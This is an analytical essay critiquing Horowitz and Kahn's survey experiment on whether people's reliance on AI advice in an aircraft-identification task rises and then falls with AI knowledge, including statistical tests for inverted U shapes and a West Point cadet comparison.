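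The polling companies YouGov and Delta Poll surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults. All nine governments had published a national AI strategy, but the countries differed in political system and in how much they invested in AI.

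Kahn and colleagues, who later ran the experiment with West Point cadets, date the original survey to 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so it had little or no chance to affect the answers. Most participants' experience of AI came from translation websites, voice assistants, film recommendations and customer-service chatbots.

The American Patriot missile system was one of the cases that motivated the study. In 2003, failures in its automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

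### Why reliance might peak in the middle

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on algorithms would rise and then fall as people gained experience. They expected novices to be averse to algorithms, people with a little knowledge to rely on them too much, and experts to judge well when to rely on them. Earlier research, by contrast, had suggested that experience with algorithms makes people trust them more, which implies that reliance should rise steadily.

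The prediction about people with a little knowledge draws on the beginner's bubble, the surge in confidence that Sanchez and Dunning found after a little practice. Their participants became overconfident in their own judgments, which in the aircraft task would make people keep their first answers. To apply the finding here, Horowitz and Kahn have to assume that people who overrate their understanding of AI will also overrate the AI. But such people might instead feel sure that they can spot its mistakes, and reject its advice more often.

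Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply the same theory to partly self-driving cars. They cite research showing that drivers who learn such a system only by using it can misunderstand or misuse it after a few encounters. Another of their examples fits the theory less well because the driver was not a beginner. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot and reported in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in calls and emails. Kahn et al. accept that even the most knowledgeable users can rely too much on a badly designed system.

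Horowitz and Kahn tested three other hypotheses alongside the curve:

- People who trust AI in general will follow an AI's advice more often.
- People will follow an adviser more often, whether human or AI, if they hear that it has had more testing and training.
- People who are more confident in their own ability at the task will be less influenced by advice.

The first two hypotheses draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. Trust here grows out of personal knowledge or shared experience, while confidence comes from outside assurances, such as test results. A person can have confidence in a system without understanding how it works.

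### The task, round by round

Participants first learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the three features of the wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and found out after each answer whether it was right. The practice also gave them an idea of how good they were at the task.

Participants then completed ten timed test rounds. In each round with advice, they gave a first answer, received an identification from a "team member" (a human analyst or an AI algorithm), were reminded of their first answer, and gave a final answer.

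In the first five rounds, which were easier, participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. In the last five, the picture could hide one of the three features completely. Because participants then had no way to check the advice by eye, Kahn and colleagues left these harder rounds out of their later count of automation bias. The original analysis of switching used all ten rounds.

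The survey randomly varied whether the adviser was a human or an AI, how much testing and training the adviser had supposedly had, and whether the advice was right, which made eight combinations. In a ninth condition, the control, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final.

The well-tested adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". The other was still being tested and trained. The descriptions of the human and the AI were identical except for the words used to name the adviser.

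These descriptions were unrelated to the quality of the advice. Both kinds of adviser were right in about half of the rounds, no better than chance. Participants could not have known this at the start, and anyone who read about extensive testing had good reason to expect better. It was therefore sensible for them to follow that adviser, even though its real accuracy did not justify doing so.

Horowitz and Kahn found that participants switched answers in 23% of all rounds with advice. In about half of those rounds, the adviser agreed with the participant's first answer. If participants almost never switched when the adviser agreed, they must have switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed.

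Participants received AI advice in an average of between four and five rounds, and the AI contradicted their first answer in about two of them. Two decisions show little about one person's habits, so the study can detect a pattern only by averaging over thousands of people with similar backgrounds.

### How the AI background index works

After the ten rounds, participants answered questions about their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience using it. Kahn and colleagues print the questions from their later version of the survey.

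The two quiz questions measured *knowledge*. One was the question about types of AI. For the other, participants had to tick every true statement in a short list, which included "machine learning is a type of artificial intelligence".

One question about exposure to AI measured *familiarity*. The options ranged from never having heard of AI to having extensive experience in AI research or development. The options in between were hearing about AI in the news or from friends, following AI news closely, and having formal education or work experience in AI. Nobody checked the answers, so people who exaggerated would look more familiar with AI than they were.

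*Experience* combined programming with the use of nine kinds of application, including search engines, translation tools, self-driving cars and robots. The survey asked participants which of these they had used and, separately, which used AI. Because the measure took both answers into account, it partly reflects whether people recognised AI, and two people who had used the same applications could get different scores.

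Horowitz and Kahn put each part on a scale from 0 to 1 and combined them:

AI background = 0.2 × knowledge + 0.4 × familiarity + 0.4 × experience

Knowledge has half the weight of the other two because so few people could answer the quiz.

Most people scored low on the index. The average was about 0.22, half of the sample scored below 0.20, and three quarters scored below about 0.31. A hypothetical participant with 0.5 for knowledge, 0.25 for familiarity and 0.3 for experience would have an index of 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.32. That would put them in the top quarter of the sample, despite getting only half marks on the quiz and having fairly little exposure to AI.

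### Switching at each level of background

Horowitz and Kahn plotted the average switching rate after AI advice against the index. The rate rose at the lowest levels of background, peaked close to the sample average, then fell and levelled out above about 0.31. So the "middling" background in this plot is that of a typical participant, which is well below the middle of the scale.

The plot does not adjust for other differences between people. Those with more AI background may also be younger or better educated, for example, which could affect how often they switch. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that adjusted for age, gender, education, political views, attitudes to AI, practice score, country, the difficulty of the round and the description of the adviser. They also accounted for several decisions coming from the same person.

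To let the relationship bend, they included both the index and its square. With B for AI background, the relevant part of the model is:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching, and it rises whenever the probability of switching rises. When B is small, B² is much smaller, so the positive term is larger than the negative one. At B = 0.2, close to the middle of the sample, the B term adds 0.26 and the B² term subtracts 0.06. At B = 1, they add 1.29 and subtract 1.55, so the net effect is negative. Both coefficients were statistically significant, the one on B² at the 5% level.

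The paper then calculates the predicted probability of switching at each level of background, with all other variables held at their averages. It does the same for each part of the index, with a separate model for each.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

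The differences are modest. Per 100 rounds of AI advice, the model predicts five more switches at the peak than at the lowest level of the index, and nine fewer at the highest level than at the peak. But the 16% is the model's prediction for a score of 1, and the highest score in the preprint's summary table is 0.86, so that end of the curve extends beyond the data.

Familiarity produces the largest rise, ten percentage points. This is consistent with the idea that hearing about AI makes people more willing to follow it. Familiarity is also the measure that relies most directly on self-reports.

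Horowitz and Kahn regard the four curves as strong initial support for their theory, and all four do rise and then fall. But the theory also predicts that experts will switch more often than novices, who reject too much advice, and less often than people in the middle, who accept too much. The familiarity results fit this prediction, with switching rates of 19% for novices, 29% for people in the middle and 22% for experts. On the other three measures, people at the top switch less than people at the bottom. If a low switching rate shows that novices are averse to algorithms, an even lower rate among experts is hard to interpret as good calibration.

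### Difficulty, testing and self-confidence

The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of other task and participant features on the switching rate. The estimates come from separate models for AI advice and human advice.

| Comparison | AI advice | Human advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harder round instead of easier | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Well-tested adviser instead of one still in testing | +1.7 | +1.6 |
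| Each additional practice aircraft identified correctly | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Women compared with men | +3.5 | +3.4 |

People had good reason to switch answers more often in the harder rounds, because they had less to see and could trust their first answers less. But the harder rounds always came after the easier ones, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the advisers could explain some of the difference.

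The description had a small effect, considering that one adviser had supposedly finished extensive testing and the other had not. The effect also varied with people's attitudes to AI, which the survey measured by asking whether they agreed or disagreed with seven statements. About 62% of respondents found AI exciting and 46% thought it more accurate than humans on balance, while 43% considered it dangerous. The description made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, but those with above-average trust switched considerably more often when the algorithm was described as well tested. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that evidence of testing matters only once people are willing to trust the technology at all.

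The evidence that trust increases reliance is less clear. In the plotted averages, the least trusting people switched less than others, but the relationship was not linear. In the model that also included AI background, the coefficient for attitudes to AI was negative and only weakly significant. If higher values mean more favourable attitudes, as they do in the trust index, this is the opposite of what the authors predicted.

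People switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst, so they did not simply prefer machines to humans. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI. The authors suggest that people may think even an unfinished algorithm is better than a half-trained analyst. One of their models gives AI advice an overall advantage of 4.5 points, but it covers all 90,160 rounds, including control rounds in which nobody could switch. Those rounds lower the rate against which the model compares AI advice.

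Horowitz and Kahn used practice scores to measure self-confidence, since participants had seen how well they did. Participants who got none of the five practice aircraft right later changed their answers in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. High scorers also paid more attention to the description of the algorithm, switching about 20% of the time when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was not. But when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, people switched about 24% of the time whatever their practice score.

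The practice scores also show how hard the task was for ordinary people. The average was 2.65 out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. The standard deviation was 1.21, only slightly above the 1.12 expected from guessing. Many participants were probably guessing or close to it, even with unlimited time and a clear view. This makes practice scores a weaker measure of skill, but they may still work as a measure of self-confidence, because a lucky guesser saw the same encouraging score as someone who had mastered the task.

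### Did people with more AI background switch more wisely?

An appendix figure in Horowitz and Kahn's preprint comes closer than the switching rate to testing whether knowledge of AI helps people use advice well.

This figure covers only the rounds in which someone switched answers after a disagreement. Switching from a wrong answer to a right one counted as accurate use and scored 100, while the reverse counted as inaccurate use and scored 0. The analysis compared people who had identified at least three of the five practice aircraft with those who had identified fewer, who were treated as having low self-confidence.

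In the low-confidence group, the average share of switches that were improvements rose from around 50% at the lowest level of AI background to nearly 70% at the highest. The authors take this as evidence that people with the most exposure to AI rely on it in a more balanced way.

This result is the strongest support for the paper's account of experts, but it leaves out everyone who kept their first answer. Suppose a participant's first answer is wrong four times and the advice is correct each time. If they accept that advice once and never accept wrong advice, they score a perfect 100 despite rejecting three of the four corrections. A high score can therefore reflect better switches without showing that people avoided algorithm aversion.

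The score also depends on how often people's first answers were right. Because the advice was right at random, someone who switches in every disagreement will make an improving switch exactly as often as their first answers are wrong. A guesser who always switches would score 50, which is what the low-confidence group scored at the lowest level of background. Someone who misread the instructions and got only 35% of first answers right would score 65 by always switching, without judging the advice. There is no obvious reason why people with more AI background would misread the instructions more often, but ruling this out would require the accuracy of first answers at each level of background.

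There were also few people with a high index. Three quarters of the whole sample had an index below about 0.31, and only some of the remaining quarter were in the low-confidence group.

### The limits the authors state

Horowitz and Kahn list three limits of the study. It used only a military scenario, so it cannot show whether people treat AI advice differently in civilian life. To test this, they suggest running military and civilian scenarios side by side. The study also covered only one military task, and its participants were members of the public, although Horowitz and Kahn are ultimately interested in the people who make security decisions.

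The researchers had defended their choice of participants in advance. They argued that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. The later experiment with cadets tested that assumption.

They also acknowledge that background and trust are hard to separate. People with more AI background tended to trust AI more, so background may affect switching partly through trust. If so, their model, which holds attitudes to AI constant, removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. The survey also assigned the advice at random but could not assign people's backgrounds, so the experiment can show that describing an adviser as well tested makes people switch more, but it cannot show in the same way that learning about AI has that effect.

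The survey's date is another complication. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person was still at an early stage of AI knowledge in 2025 and that a new public sample would behave much as the old one did, but they had no new sample to test this. The 2022 questionnaire, with its questions about search engines and voice assistants, may also miss much of what people have since learned from using chatbots, including from seeing them make mistakes.

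## Does AI reliance really rise and then fall with knowledge?

Horowitz and Kahn's case for an inverted U, a relationship that rises to a peak and then falls, depends heavily on one coefficient. In their model of how often people switched after AI advice, the coefficient on the square of AI background was negative and statistically significant. This shows only that the relationship bends downwards, though many researchers take such a result as proof of an inverted U. The relationship would also bend downwards if switching rose for a while and then levelled off.

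Switching would have to fall, not just level off, to fit their theory that experts learn when to question an algorithm. If it levels off, people with some exposure to AI follow its advice more than novices do, but further knowledge doesn't change how often they follow it.

### How a plateau can look like a peak

Suppose five equally large groups, ordered from least to most AI background, switch in 20%, 23%, 25%, 25% and 25% of rounds. More background never reduces switching in this example. The table compares these rates with the best-fitting quadratic curve and extends both to two higher levels of background that hardly anyone reaches.

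| Level of AI background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real switching rate (%) | 20 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Quadratic fitted to levels 1 to 5 (%) | 20.1 | 23.0 | 24.7 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 23.2 | 20.4 |

The fitted curve peaks near level 4 and then falls, although the real rates never fall. A quadratic curve cannot level off, so if it bends to follow a slowing rise, it must eventually turn down. The error is largest at levels 6 and 7, which have too few people to correct the fit. With a large enough sample, the squared term would still be statistically significant.

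*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) describes a real case of this in a study of 188 creative workers. The workers rated how much they used AI at work on a seven-point scale, and their supervisors rated their creativity. The squared term for AI use was significant, and the published paper concluded that creativity was highest at moderate levels of use. But 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 on AI use, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the workers who scored below 2, the inverted U disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data. The apparent decline among heavy users came from the steep rise among people who barely used AI.

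Horowitz and Kahn's participants were also crowded at the low end, with half of them below 0.20 on an index that runs to 1.

Economists have similarly disputed a well-known article by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which reported that innovation is greatest at moderate levels of competition. *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the plotted data look like a flattening curve without the line drawn through them.

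### Two stricter tests

Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, propose testing for an inverted U by checking the slope at both ends of the data. For a quadratic curve a + bx + cx², the slope at x is b + 2cx. It must be positive at the lowest value of x in the data and negative at the highest. Researchers run a one-sided test at each end, and both must be significant. Equivalently, they can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the turning point, the value of x at which the curve stops rising, and check that the whole interval lies within the range of the data.

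Lind and Mehlum illustrate the test with data on income and inequality from 29 countries. By the usual method, the evidence for an inverted U looked strong because both coefficients were nearly three times their standard errors. But the turning point was close to the highest incomes in the data, and the downward slope at those incomes was only 1.85 times its standard error. The inverted U passed the test, but the evidence for it was weaker than it had looked from the coefficients.

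This test assumes that the true relationship is quadratic. In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) calls that assumption unjustified and untestable. In some of his simulations, quadratic tests found a U shape every time in data from a logarithmic curve, which always rises.

His alternative, which he published in full in *Two Lines* (2018), estimates one straight line for low values of x and another for high values. There is an inverted U if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down and both slopes are significant. Each line only estimates the average slope on its side, so it does not have to fit the data closely. The lines also do not have to meet, because forcing them to would let the data on one side affect the slope on the other.

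Deciding where to divide the data is the difficult part. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves the dividing point to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. He also recommends standard errors that allow the amount of noise to vary across the data, after a reader, Yair Heller, found a case in which the original version gave false positives about 20% of the time. When Simonsohn applied the two-lines test to the creativity study, the inverted U was far from significant (p = 0.81).

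### Where the nine-country curve turns

Horowitz and Kahn's preprint reports neither test. It does not give the turning point of the fitted curve either, but this follows from the two coefficients:

turning point = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42

About three quarters of participants scored below 0.31, so the fitted curve is still rising for at least that share of the sample. The table gives the predicted switching rate at several points. The preprint reports the rates at 0, the peak and 1, and the others follow from its coefficients and the reported starting rate of 20%.

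| AI background index | Position in the sample | Predicted switching rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest score | 20% |
| 0.20 | About half score lower | 23% |
| 0.31 | About three quarters score lower | 24% |
| 0.42 | Turning point | 25% |
| 0.86 | Highest score in the summary table | 19% |
| 1 | Nobody | 16% |

Within the range of the data, the predicted fall from the peak is between five and six percentage points, not the nine reported. The preprint's text gives the highest score as 0.90 instead of 0.86, but the prediction at 0.90 is also about 19%.

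This correction partly helps Horowitz and Kahn, because rates of 16% for experts and 20% for novices did not fit their theory well. The predicted rate drops below the novices' rate only above an index of 0.83, which hardly anyone can have reached. At an index of 0.6, it is about 24%, just below the peak and above the novices' rate, as the theory requires.

Lind and Mehlum's test works for models of yes-or-no outcomes such as switching. At an index of 0, the slope is 1.289 with a standard error of 0.483, so the rise is clearly significant. At 0.86, the slope is 1.289 − 2 × 1.547 × 0.86, or −1.37. Its standard error depends on the correlation between the two estimated coefficients, and the preprint does not report that correlation. The correlation is usually strongly negative when the coefficients are for a variable with only positive values and for that variable's square. If it were −0.9,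 the standard error would be about 0.72, and the curve would pass the test at the 5% level.

But very few people scored near 0.86. Lind and Mehlum suggest testing a narrower range to check that an inverted U holds beyond the extremes of the data. An index of 0.5 is already almost two standard deviations above the sample average. The slope there is −0.26, but its standard error is about 0.30 under the same assumed correlation, which is too large to distinguish a decline from a plateau. The 90% confidence interval for the turning point would run from about 0.30 to 0.69.

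So the curve probably passes Lind and Mehlum's test over the full range, if a quadratic is the right shape. Simonsohn's test doesn't assume a quadratic, but it requires each participant's answers.

The unadjusted averages give some evidence of a rise and fall that doesn't depend on a quadratic. They peak near an index of 0.2 and then fall until about 0.31, a range that contains roughly a quarter of the sample. However, the fitted model predicts a small rise over the same range. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the difference between the two plots to the control variables, the adjustment for country and the clustering of standard errors, but clustering only changes the uncertainty around a curve, not its position. If adjusting for age, education, country and other differences between people moved the peak from 0.2 to 0.42, those differences must explain part of the fall in the raw averages.

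The two plots may also describe different people. The fitted model uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, because it includes political views and attitudes to AI, and many participants lacked a score for one or the other. The questions about attitudes to AI offered "don't know" as an answer, and people who had barely heard of AI may well have chosen it more often. If so, the model leaves out many of the novices whose behaviour it is meant to estimate.

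### What else could produce the curve

Even a real fall in switching might not mean less automation bias, because switching includes following good advice. The difficulty of the task makes this problem worse. If participants were right 53% of the time in the timed rounds, as they were in practice, the advice would be right in 47% of disagreements, since its quality was random. Out of every 100 switches, 47 would correct a mistake and 53 would create one, for a net loss of six correct answers. The nine extra switches per 100 rounds at the peak of the curve, compared with its reported end, would therefore reduce the number of correct answers by about half an answer.

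But participants had reason to expect a well-tested algorithm to beat chance, so anyone who was guessing should have followed it whenever they disagreed with it. Even where reliance peaked, people followed the AI in only about half of their disagreements with it. Given what they knew, many of them arguably relied on it too little.

Kahn and colleagues come closer to measuring automation bias because they count only rounds with wrong advice that participants could have checked by eye. They analysed 870 such rounds, completed by West Point cadets and by young, university-educated members of the original sample. AI background had no significant effect on whether people followed the wrong advice (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116). But the researchers tested only for a straight-line relationship, and the best straight line would be nearly flat if errors rose and then fell by similar amounts.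 The result therefore neither supports nor refutes the curve as an account of automation bias.

Careless participants could also create a peak. Someone who ticks answers at random will probably score near the middle of the index, well above an honest novice, because they will claim moderate familiarity with AI, report using some of the listed applications and get some quiz questions right. If they also choose their final identifications at random, they will switch in about half the rounds. Suppose attentive people switch 20% of the time whatever their AI background. If one in six people at the middle levels answers at random, the average there rises to 25%, the height of the reported peak.

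That would be a lot of careless participants, but surveys sometimes have that many. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, report that 41.9% of the students in one of their laboratory studies failed an attention check. Horowitz and Kahn could test for carelessness by counting how often people at each level of background changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, which attentive people have little reason to do. Their model includes the practice score, but that is a poor measure of carelessness because most attentive participants also scored close to chance.

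Comparing AI advice with human advice would help to separate these explanations. A peak caused by misunderstanding AI should appear only when the adviser is an algorithm, while one caused by carelessness or a general willingness to take advice should also appear when the adviser is a human analyst. The experiment had 40,255 rounds with human advice, slightly more than with AI advice, but Horowitz and Kahn fitted their curves only to the AI rounds, and their model of human advice leaves out AI background. Other influences on switching, such as gender, the difficulty of the round and the description of the adviser, had similar effects for both kinds of advice, so AI background may well do the same.

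### What supports the curve

Horowitz and Kahn have some good replies. They preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data, and their theory predicted a rise followed by a fall, so they did not try several shapes and then explain the one that fitted. They also had about 9,000 participants from nine countries, and they found a similar curve for the index and for each of its three parts.

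But preregistration does not solve the problem with the squared term. The analysis in the creativity study that Simonsohn criticised was also described as preregistered. A large sample protects against flukes, but if the true relationship levels off, more data will make the misleading squared term more statistically significant.

The separate curves for quiz knowledge, experience and familiarity are more informative, but they are not independent confirmations, because all three analyses use the same decisions by the same people. The turning point is 0.35 for quiz knowledge and 0.41 for experience, calculated from the coefficients, and about 0.55 for familiarity, inferred from the reported switching rates. Kahn and colleagues give averages for 702 of the original participants, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Their average familiarity score was only 0.20, so few of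 them can have been on the falling side of the familiarity curve. Their average quiz score was 0.27, much closer to the turning point for quiz knowledge.

The quiz is therefore the best evidence that reliance falls. If the correlation between its two coefficients is again −0.9, the downward slope is significant at a quiz score of 0.6, well short of the maximum. The quiz is also the only part of the index that tests what people know.

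Yet the fall could be due to careful reading. People who read quiz questions carefully will tend to score higher, and they will also make fewer random switches. If this explains the fall, they should also switch less after human advice.

### Are novices really averse to AI?

The rising half of the curve depends on the claim that people who know little about AI are reluctant to use it. Most people seem to expect this. Tully and colleagues asked 301 online participants to predict how knowledge of AI affects the desire to use it, and 64% said people who know more would want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

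Tully and colleagues found the opposite in most of their seven studies. The six that surveyed individuals measured AI literacy with multiple-choice tests, not self-ratings. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower on average, or half a point for ten answers. Students with lower AI literacy were also more likely to use the chatbot at all, so the result did not come only from knowledgeable students editing its text more.

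In another study, 401 online workers said how often they had used AI tools in the previous six months. Those who scored lower on a 17-question test of AI knowledge reported more use. This was a demanding test of the hypothesis because using AI might teach people about it. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for general knowledge, openness to new technology and desire for autonomy.

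Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found that residents were less positive about AI in countries with more AI expertise. This is weaker evidence, because the expertise measure combined things like AI job titles, programming activity and online courses, and is a poor guide to what an average resident knows. Adjusting for each country's level of human development reduced the coefficient from −8.8 to −5.3.

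One proposed explanation is that people who don't understand how AI works are more interested in using it because they are more likely to find it magical and feel awe at what it does. For example, they might suppose that an AI that predicts how funny a joke is must have a sense of humour, while someone who knows about pattern matching would be less impressed. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy thought AI was less capable and feared it more, but were still slightly more interested in using it.

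This does not flatly contradict Horowitz and Kahn, because the relationship between AI literacy and favouring AI depends on the task. In their final study, Tully and colleagues asked 1,006 people whether they would prefer an AI or a human to do various tasks. People with lower AI literacy were more favourable to AI for tasks that seem to require distinctly human qualities, such as emotion or humour. The relationship reversed for tasks that rely on abilities people also attribute to machines, such as logic or calculation. Matching an aircraft's wings and tail to a guide seems closer to the second kind of task. Novices might therefore be reluctant to follow an algorithm when identifying aircraft but keen to have a chatbot write a poem.

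The reversal fits the rising half of the curve but is not evidence for the fall. The researchers fitted straight lines, which cannot reveal a peak. Most of their participants might also have been beyond any peak. The undergraduates answered 17 of the 25 questions correctly on average, whereas almost nobody in the aircraft experiment got full marks on two questions. If people with so much knowledge are on the falling side, a straight line through their answers would slope downwards. Wanting to use AI is also different from accepting a particular piece of advice, because a person may like consulting a chatbot and still check everything it produces.

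*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) develops that last possibility in a framework that predicts AI literacy will shift students' use of AI from dependence towards checking and critical evaluation, rather than reduce it. If that is right, counting how often people accept advice could miss most of what knowledge changes.

Research on expertise in the task itself suggests another reason people at the top of the AI background scale might switch less. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which novices follow poor advice too readily and experts reject good advice. Experienced radiologists, for instance, were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The review identifies people's confidence in their own competence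 as the main cause.

Wolczynski and colleagues ran an experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help. Participants who considered themselves financial experts accepted less of the advice as the session went on, even though it was always appropriate. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own judgment. The decline was smaller when the AI withheld its advice on some decisions.

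These participants rated their expertise in finance, not their knowledge of AI. But someone who reports extensive experience with AI may also feel more capable in general, and five practice aircraft would capture little of that confidence. Such a person would switch less often whether the algorithm was right or wrong, and the curve would fall because of algorithm aversion, not better judgment.

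## West Point cadets compared with the public

Researchers have to count the wrong advice people follow separately from the right advice they reject to find out whether people who know a lot about AI rely on it more wisely or just less. Kahn and colleagues tried to do this by repeating the aircraft task with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets knew more about AI than civilians of a similar age and followed wrong advice less than half as often.

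The researchers recruited the cadets in May 2025 through an introductory course in international relations that every cadet must take. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points for completing the survey. Of these, 236 completed it, taking a median of 12 minutes. The comparison group was the 702 participants in the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

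Kahn and colleagues saw reasons to expect that cadets would over-rely on AI more than civilians, and reasons to expect that they would do so less. Officers who have to decide quickly might hand too much of the work to a machine, especially if they know their own limits better than the machine's. But West Point teaches all cadets the basics of AI, and cadets can expect to use such systems in combat, so they have a strong motive to learn when the systems are likely to fail. Either way, the researchers predicted that cadets would reject good advice less often than civilians.

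### What the cadets brought to the task

| Average | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Quiz knowledge of AI | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Familiarity with AI | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Experience of AI | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Women | 57% | 28% |

The index differs slightly from the original. Kahn and colleagues gave knowledge, familiarity and experience equal weight because 33 of the 236 cadets got full marks on both quiz questions, which almost nobody had done in the original survey. They also counted a degree in science or engineering as part of experience. They recalculated the public's scores the same way.

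Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public but less convinced that it outperforms people. For the statement that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed was +26.6 among the public and −6.9 among cadets. Cadets were therefore less inclined from the start to assume that the AI's answer was better than their own.

### Errors that people could have avoided

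The original experiment counted every change of answer. Under the stricter definition, a change counts as automation bias only if the AI had wrongly contradicted the participant's first answer and the round was one of the five easier ones, in which participants could check the advice by eye.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in the denominator | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
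| Rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, model estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The model's estimates are about twice the raw percentages because they have a different denominator. The raw percentages appear to divide the errors by all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. Each participant had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, which should give about 1,560 such rounds for the public and 524 for the cadets, close to the reported totals. The model uses only the rounds with wrong advice, which are about half of the total. Dividing the public's 143 errors by half of its 1,592 rounds gives 18%, almost exactly the model's estimate.

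The AI can wrongly contradict someone only if their first answer was right, so neither percentage is the chance that a person gives in when this happens. Cadets' first answers were probably right more often, which gave them proportionally more chances to give in. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, the AI wrongly contradicted the public about 414 times and the cadets about 199 times. The public would then have given in about 35% of those times and the cadets about 10%, a wider gap than the reported one.

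The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Correct advice can contradict only a wrong first answer. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have had correct advice. For cadets to have rejected a correction in 229 of those rounds, almost 90% of their first answers in them would have to be wrong, yet they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The count most likely includes rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer and the participant kept it.

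If so, the two rates of about 45% are weak evidence about aversion, since neither could be much higher than 50%. Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that cadets are as reluctant as civilians to accept good advice, and that aversion is more common than automation bias in both groups. Both conclusions may be right, but testing them would require counting only the rounds in which the AI correctly contradicted a participant.

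The difference in automation bias is better supported, although the cadets made only 20 automation bias errors. The model accounts for repeated decisions by the same person and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its 95% confidence intervals for automation bias are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. The cadets clearly showed less automation bias, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

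### Responding to evidence about the adviser

Kahn and colleagues report two sets of switching rates and do not explain the difference. In their summary tables, the public switched in 23% of rounds with advice and the cadets in 14%, but their discussion of the results gives 11.6% and 6.5%. The lower rates are about half the higher ones, which would happen if someone counted switches in only half of the rounds but divided by all of them. In both sets, cadets switched about 40% less often than the public.

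The comparisons between types of adviser use the lower set:

| Switching rate | Well tested | Still in testing | AI | Human analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 11.7% | 11.4% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Cadets | 8.5% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Young civilians barely responded to either distinction. Kahn and colleagues connect the cadets' behaviour with West Point's aim of teaching "justified confidence", which means expecting a system to be as accurate as it really is.

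Preferring a tested adviser to an untested one is sensible, but it takes no knowledge of AI. Someone who skims the instructions will miss the distinction however much they know about AI, so inattention could also explain the civilians' indifference.

Cadets switched 46% less often than civilians after AI advice and 45% less often after human advice (last two columns). If cadets resisted AI advice because they understood AI, the gap should be noticeably larger for AI advice. The two gaps are nearly equal, so most of the cadets' caution seems to apply to advice in general.

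### Are the cadets further along the curve?

Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along the nine-country curve than the public, closer to the experts who know when to trust an algorithm. In their interpretation, the cadets' higher AI scores and lower rate of automation bias support the theory that reliance on AI first rises and then falls as people learn more about it.

In the original equation, switching peaks at an AI background of about 0.42. The cadets averaged 0.41, so their switching rate should be near the maximum. Reweighting the index makes little difference, since with the original weights the cadets would average about 0.39 and the public would still average 0.25. The equation predicts switching rates of about 25% for the cadets and 24% for the public, but the actual rates were 14% and 23%.

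The authors' interpretation fits the unadjusted averages from 2022 better. Those averages peaked near 0.2 and levelled out above 0.31, which would put the civilians near the peak and the cadets beyond it. The separate curve for quiz scores also peaks early, at 0.35, and the cadets averaged 0.53. But the quiz equation predicts that the cadets, who are not far past that peak, would switch only about one percentage point less often than the public, which leaves most of the nine-point gap unexplained.

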